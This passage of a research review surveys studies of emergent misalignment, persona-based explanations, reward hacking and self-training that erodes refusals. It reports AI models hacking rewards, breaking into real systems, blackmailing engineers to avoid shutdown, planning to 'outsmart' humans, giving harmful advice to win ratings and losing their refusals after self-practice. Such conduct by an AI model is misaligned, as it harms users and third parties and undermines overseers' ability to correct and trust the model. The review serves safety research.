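Developers rarely train a model on bad data alone, and Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good data can hide the resulting misalignment without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, the figure rose to 22.3%. For the later model GPT-4.1, it rose to 31.2%.

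In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, where every fish recipe contained poison and every other recipe was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The question had nothing to do with cooking, so the misalignment was also broader than in training.

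Even training on good data afterwards may not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to fully suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on up to 10,000 such examples after the insecure code, but prompts that resembled code could still bring the misalignment back. They also trained GPT-4.1 on the educational control data from 2025, and it seemed fine until a prompt mentioned an educational purpose, when it too became misaligned.

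These experiments measured behaviour in conversation, mostly by asking short questions and having another AI model judge the answers. They show that an imitation-trained model can have quite different tendencies in different contexts, so good behaviour in one context is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. They don't establish that a model has a lasting objective of harming people.

### Choosing among characters

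*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of these results based on pretraining. To predict the next line of a story or a forum argument, a model needs some representation of what the speaker wants, so pretraining teaches it to simulate a huge variety of characters, or personas. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and credit the general idea to earlier writers.

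On this account, a training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. In its strictest form, which the three consider somewhat too strong, training works like Bayes' rule. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ the request and $y$ the answer in the training data, then

$$P(c \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c).$$

Suppose a language model initially assigns a 99.9% chance to the Assistant being a conscientious programmer and 0.1% to its being a saboteur. A conscientious programmer leaves an unmentioned security flaw in 1% of tasks, and a saboteur does so in 90%. By Bayes' rule, the saboteur's probability rises to 8% after one flawed answer and 89% after a second. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would be equally likely to supply it, so the probabilities would stay the same. Contrastive IRL uses the same rule to infer goals instead of characters.

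This explains why the educational data seemed harmless. It also explains inoculation prompting, in which developers change the requests in the training data to make bad answers acceptable, for example by stating that the user wants insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

The account also fits some odder results. Researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered that the United States has 38 states, as a person in the nineteenth century might. Another model was trained on documents describing an assistant called Pangolin that responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. The stories about well-behaved AI may have worked similarly.

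Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment, rather than from alien drives. This prediction is useful for forecasting an AI's objectives. In one of their examples, developers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the idea almost certainly came from text.

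### Looking for the characters inside the model

Researchers can test part of this account with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after it learned to give bad advice. A "toxic persona" feature most strongly controlled the resulting misalignment. In pretraining documents, it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

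Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. In each of the other three models, they also tested 50 randomly chosen features, which almost never had such an effect.

The researchers searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most strongly, to find out what kind of text the features come from. They found many stories about villains and domination, along with sarcastic blog posts and accounts of abuse. The models' training data are secret, so the researchers used a public collection that is probably similar. The search also can't establish that such documents created the features, only that they match them.

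The researchers then fine-tuned models on the documents themselves, reformatted as answers to questions. At most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and in that case almost a third of all its answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new, model-generated questions and answers inspired by the same documents raised the figure to as much as 10.4%, with far less incoherence. The model that reached 10.4% gave only 4.0% misaligned answers when the synthetic questions and answers were inspired by random documents.

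A model may therefore learn a villainous character from human writing, though fine-tuning on such writing may not readily bring that character out. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant, and that machine-written examples do this efficiently. They can't yet tell whether this efficiency comes from the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style. As far as they know, every demonstration of emergent misalignment has used either synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues did test human-written data, and found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

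### What counts against the persona account

Some model behaviour doesn't resemble that of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that the equation was incorrect and then reversed itself. Certain strings of near-gibberish can make models comply with harmful requests, although no plausible person would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model trying and failing to portray the Assistant. That may be right, but it makes their account harder to disprove, because any unhuman behaviour can be explained as a failed portrayal.

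The account also explains results better than it predicts them. Sabotaged code obviously suggests a saboteur, but few people would have guessed that an aesthetic preference would suggest a character who also gives harmful advice. Marks and colleagues cite the experiment with stories about AI as support, but it only partly fits the account, because the model that learned from bad stories throughout pretraining behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

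The Assistant's preferences can show up even in text where the Assistant isn't speaking. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant the model would get a task it tends to prefer, and tails meant it would have to work out how to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So post-training had changed more than how the Assistant talks. Perhaps the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, or perhaps the model has acquired preferences of its own.

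Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe how training could create a drive that no character has. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it could learn to switch characters when a user is getting bored. Each character might be sincere and have no interest in holding anyone's attention, so an owner who understood every character would still miss that the system as a whole was pursuing engagement.

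### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to adopt a bad character. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned without seeing examples of bad advice from another source. In its written reasoning, it sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy" persona or AntiGPT. The researchers argue that the model probably drew on something it had already learned, because a reward carries far less information than a written example.

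Developers sometimes reward the wrong behaviour by accident. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the company's production training, the kind it uses for models it releases. Tice and colleagues cite the study as evidence that emergent misalignment can arise in realistic post-training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further training on human feedback left one model misaligned only in certain contexts, much like their own models. Anthropic has used inoculation prompts, which present reward hacking as permitted, in its production training. In smaller experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that such prompts can themselves trigger misalignment, although less so when a model learns from its own answers.

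The effect of reward hacking seems to depend on the details. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to hack the rewards on real coding tasks, but the models did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Those changes are still bad, but they look more like ways to get away with cheating than like the behavior of a fictional villain.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, examines cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises that they had been told were simulations. Anthropic concluded that the models had favoured whatever reasoning justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. This followed a longer investigation than the one behind its July suggestion that the models took the real targets to be part of the simulation. It found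 no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise.

The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident individually, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% that way. Further hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention that possibility but did not significantly change its actions. Telling it unambiguously that it was on the live internet stopped it from continuing by the same route.

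Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. When Anthropic replayed the incident with a notice that access was forbidden, the model acted against the target in 23% of replays, down from 69%. An operator's note forbidding access stopped it completely. Two models from the same company did similar harm for apparently different reasons, so a warning that worked on one might have failed on the other.

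People also talk themselves into things and get so absorbed in a task that they stop asking whether they should be doing it, but this resemblance doesn't show that the models learned these motives from people. Reinforcement learning could also have produced them, because it rewards finishing the task, and explaining away obstacles would often help with that. Anthropic found mild versions of biased reasoning in a few per cent of training episodes. These did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a root cause.

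Anthropic did show that later training can change the tendency. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained one copy with more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these exercises, a legitimate barrier makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both had the same pretraining. In another test, none of the eight production models attacked a simulated outside company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

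Eight Claude models, all pretrained on human text, took severely harmful actions in 12% to 82% of runs of one simulated exercise, depending on the model, so pretraining alone does not determine a model's objective.

### The comparison nobody can make

Every frontier language model combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and no comparably capable model has learned without human text. Tice and colleagues changed part of the text without changing post-training, and Anthropic changed part of the reinforcement learning without changing the text. Both changes mattered, but neither experiment shows what goals a capable model would develop if it had never learned from people.

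*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The models may have learned this from people and from stories, which are full of characters who will do anything to survive. But staying switched on also helps with almost any goal, so an agent that had never encountered a story might resist shutdown too. Pretraining on self-chosen goals would avoid the problem if it comes from the stories, but not if it comes from the usefulness of staying on.

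### Familiar motives, unexpected triggers

On a hopeful reading of this evidence, human text gives a model motives that people can recognise. An investigator who finds a feature for sarcasm or deception can interpret it because human examples of both are common. Developers can also get some of the conduct they want by writing stories about it. Marks and colleagues point out that systems trained by reinforcement learning without human data, such as the Go programs, cannot have drawn their agency from human characters. The same would be true of an agent pretrained on self-chosen goals, so people would have no human examples to help them interpret its tendencies.

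On a darker reading, language models also learn to imitate villains from human text, and a small amount of unrelated training can make them act like one. This weakens Byrnes's argument that a language model's kindness is some evidence of harmlessness because it comes from people. The model's cruelty also comes from people, and a kind answer in one situation doesn't rule out a cruel one in another.

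Both readings can be true, because recognising a motive is easier than predicting when it will appear. For example, someone who knew every villain in the training data would not have known to ask the recipe model about fishing. Human text seems to narrow the range of bad objectives people need to consider, which helps them work out what went wrong. It has been much less help to them in predicting which model will go wrong or what will trigger it.

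## Language models that set their own tasks

Some language models first learn from human text, then invent problems and practise solving them. Researchers have tested how often such models refuse harmful requests before and after this practice, which helps show whether the models keep habits they learned from people.

### Inventing problems and solving them

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to write coding problems and solve them. "Zero" means that people supplied no problems or answers for this stage, though the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

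Each problem is built from a short program, an input and the output that the program produces from that input. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model looks at some of its earlier problems and writes a new program with an input.
2. The system runs the program in Python. It discards programs that crash, use forbidden software packages or give different outputs when run twice. For the rest, it records the output.
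3. The model tries to work out a missing part. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. The system checks the answer by running code and rewards the model for getting it right.

The model also earns a reward for the problems it sets. If it solves a share $s$ of its attempts at a problem, that reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

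The reward is highest for problems the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring problems of moderate difficulty. A problem solved in four of eight attempts earns 0.5, and one solved only once earns 0.875. ULEE, the method tested in grid worlds, picks more evenly from a wide middle range of difficulty.

Practising on tasks it set itself raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. At the time, the best model of the same size trained on human-written problems scored 48.6%. The coding model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

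### A plan to outsmart people

Zhao and colleagues also reported some worrying reasoning from a version based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. At training step 132, while inventing a problem, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment". They say such reasoning was occasional and mention several instances.

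The context makes the passage less alarming. The researchers' instructions asked for a program whose behaviour would be hard to work out, and described the problem as an IQ test for a "test subject". This was close to asking the model to outsmart the reader, and the reward favoured problems that the solver usually failed to solve. The model added the contempt for people itself, and may well have picked it up from stories, where clever machines often talk like this. We can't blame the practice without knowing how often the original Llama model writes such things when given the same instructions.

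The passage is weak evidence of a new objective, since the rest of the published reasoning is only a plan for a convoluted program, much like what the model was instructed to write. Zhao and colleagues still conclude that systems like theirs need human oversight, and acknowledge that they did not work out how to manage such systems safely.

### When a model marks its own work

Python can check what a program outputs, but many questions have no such test. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a vote instead. They made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each question ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a share $p$ of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

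$$r=1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed, and earns a reward for matching the vote.

Three rounds of training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 49.9%. The same model scored 46.4% when trained with Absolute Zero. But the labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The vote matched those answers on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A fourth round of training lowered the model's mathematics score by about 2.5 points, and smaller models peaked earlier. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that this is a fundamental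 problem for self-training.

The designers wanted correct answers, but they rewarded the Solver for agreeing with itself. On easy questions, the answers it agrees on are usually correct. By the third round, more than a third of the labels were wrong, so the Solver was often rewarded for repeating its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues measured the labels and the test scores, but these don't show whether the Solver had come to aim for agreement rather than truth. Absolute Zero avoids this problem by using Python to compute the answers, but this works only for questions that a program can settle.

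Later systems use other sources of feedback. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a question-writer and a solver with feedback from an external search tool. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. When answers are a matter of taste, a language model judge will apply standards it learned largely from people.

### Refusals that fade with practice

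Practising harmless problems can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave standard sets of harmful requests to four Absolute Zero models and to the models they were trained from. All four gave safe answers less often than their starting models. The researchers also repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

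The researchers inspected the problems one of these models had written for itself and found only ordinary coding tasks. This differs from emergent misalignment, where the training examples contain bad behaviour. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Shao and colleagues suggest that safety is a shallow layer, added late in training, that further training easily weakens. But the four Absolute Zero models began as base models, not yet trained as assistants. Any tendency they had to refuse presumably came from pretraining, so practice on their own tasks would have weakened something they learned there.

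SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, also became less safe as it trained. It practises on tasks that another model writes to suit its current ability, and its success rate on tasks in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. Before training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites. A more skilful agent can do more damage even if its intentions stay the same, so Shao and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge what the agent was trying to do. By this measure, unsafe intentions became more common in most risk categories.

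*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) gives the clearest figures. It tested three small models, already trained as assistants, on 520 harmful requests before and after 500 steps of a self-training method called EVOL-RL.

| Model | Requests refused before | Requests refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% |

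Most of the drop in refusals came in the first 200 steps. Refusals fell to a similar level when the researchers trained the same models with Absolute Zero.

It isn't clear that inventing the problems weakened the models' safety. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety. A proper control would give the same model the same amount of reinforcement learning on human-written problems. Liu and colleagues may have run something close to this control by accident. They describe EVOL-RL as using self-generated problems, but Huang and colleagues class it with methods that need an existing set of problems. If Huang and colleagues are right, refusals fell about as far whether or not the model wrote the problems, and further training of either kind may be enough to weaken safety.

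The loss is also largely preventable. Liu and colleagues identified the internal features that contributed most to refusals, less than 2% of the total, and penalised changes to them during training. The models still refused more than 95% of harmful requests and gained about as much skill as they did without the penalty. But the penalty can make a model overcautious. At the strength they recommend, Liu and colleagues report only that one model refused fewer than 18% of harmless requests. The method also requires a model that already refuses harmful requests.

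### Losing a refusal or gaining an aim

A model that stops refusing harmful requests has become less safe, but it hasn't necessarily acquired an aim of its own. When it writes malicious software on request, the harmful aim is the user's. Deciding to write such software without being asked would be a different and more worrying change. Tests made of harmful requests can detect only whether a model has stopped refusing them.

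Another of Shao and colleagues' experiments comes closer to the second. They gave seven leading models of 2025 written records of earlier conversations and customers' ratings of them, without training the models. In one set of records, refunds earned high ratings and explanations of company policy earned low ones. An agent with these records issued a refund to a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy. In a medical version, Claude 4 Sonnet told someone with a gunshot wound to call an ambulance, but Gemini 2.5 Pro advised the person to rest and breathe deeply, because past patients had disliked being sent to hospital.

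Models including GPT-5 chose the highly rated but harmful action in more than 60% of cases when they had the records, and no model did so without them. The researchers' instructions had already defined success as a rating of at least 90 out of 100, so this is better described as reward hacking, with an aim that people had specified badly, than as a desire for good ratings that the agents had acquired. Telling the models to treat the records as reference material rather than rules reduced the harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

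Such changes are harder to predict when they happen suddenly. Refusals faded gradually during self-training, so regular tests would have caught the decline. But in a simulated run of 100 customer conversations, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then changed abruptly after it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would have given wrong predictions for the rest.

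### Drifting away from human data

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a post about agents that learn by imitation, gives a reason to expect changes like these. It describes an agent that first learns from human attempts at a task, each labelled with its score. To do well, the agent imitates the high-scoring attempts. It then adds its own attempts to the training data and learns from the mixture.

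The post argues that this should be safer than ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent explores by trying variations on what people do. A new kind of bad behaviour would at first look unusual to the agent, so people might have time to notice and correct it. But the agent's own attempts gradually make up more of the data, and eventually breaking vases or deceiving people could look both normal and successful. As one safeguard, the post suggests keeping a fixed share of human data, such as 50%.

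The time people would have depends on how selective the agent is. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 uses a deceptive trick that always scores in the top 5%, and the agent imitates only that top 5%. The trick then appears in 2% of its new attempts. If the agent learns only from its own latest attempts after that, the trick's share rises to 40% in the next round and 100% in the one after. Keeping half the data human slows the rise only a little. The shares are then 2%, 21% and 100%, because the human examples rarely score highly enough for the agent to imitate them. A fixed share of human data therefore may not stop a reliably high-scoring trick from spreading, unless people also mark it down.

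The self-training results support the prediction of drift, but suggest that it can also happen when no bad behaviour is rewarded. In Absolute Zero, the model practised code and was never rewarded for harmful answers, yet it refused requests less often. Human data may therefore need to cover the habits people want the agent to keep, as well as the task it is practising.

One result also counts against the post's hope that imitation would be safer than reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues collected the correct solutions that a 7-billion-parameter coding model had produced during Absolute Zero training, then trained the original model to copy them. The resulting model gave safe answers 52.25% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. This was a preliminary test on a single model. It included neither human examples nor human feedback, so it didn't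 test the post's safeguards. Still, it shows that an agent that learns by imitating itself doesn't necessarily stay close to human behaviour.

### Where the idea of a good problem comes from

These models chose their own problems, but people strongly shaped those choices. Zhao and colleagues asked for creative programs that require "deep algorithmic reasoning" and listed what to avoid. The resulting problems often resembled textbook exercises, such as finding the area of a triangle from its sides.

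The researchers also trained a model only to solve problems, not to write better ones. It improved from 39.8% to 45.4%, compared with 46.8% for the full method. About four fifths of the gain therefore came while the model wrote problems using only its instructions and what it had already learned about good problems. Training the question-writer, called the Challenger, mattered more in R-Zero. With an untrained Challenger, an 8-billion-parameter model achieved about two thirds of the full gain and a 4-billion-parameter model about one third.

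An agent with no human pretraining would start without any such idea. It might aim for the states it has visited least, and it would have no learned refusals to lose. These experiments therefore can't show what goals it would favour or how it would treat people. They are more relevant to a plan to teach an agent considerate habits first and let it practise afterwards, because they show that the practice can weaken those habits.

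Agents pretrained on self-chosen goals would learn in the opposite order, receiving human guidance last. Huang and colleagues found that this order had some benefit in mathematics. Models that practised with R-Zero and then trained on human-labelled problems scored 2.35 to 3.69 points higher than models trained only on the human-labelled problems. Mixing self-generated and human-labelled problems from the start worked less well. These scores measure skill, but the same design could test safety. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same safety training, one before self-practice and one after. They could then compare how often each copy refuses harmful requests and how well those refusals persist through further training.
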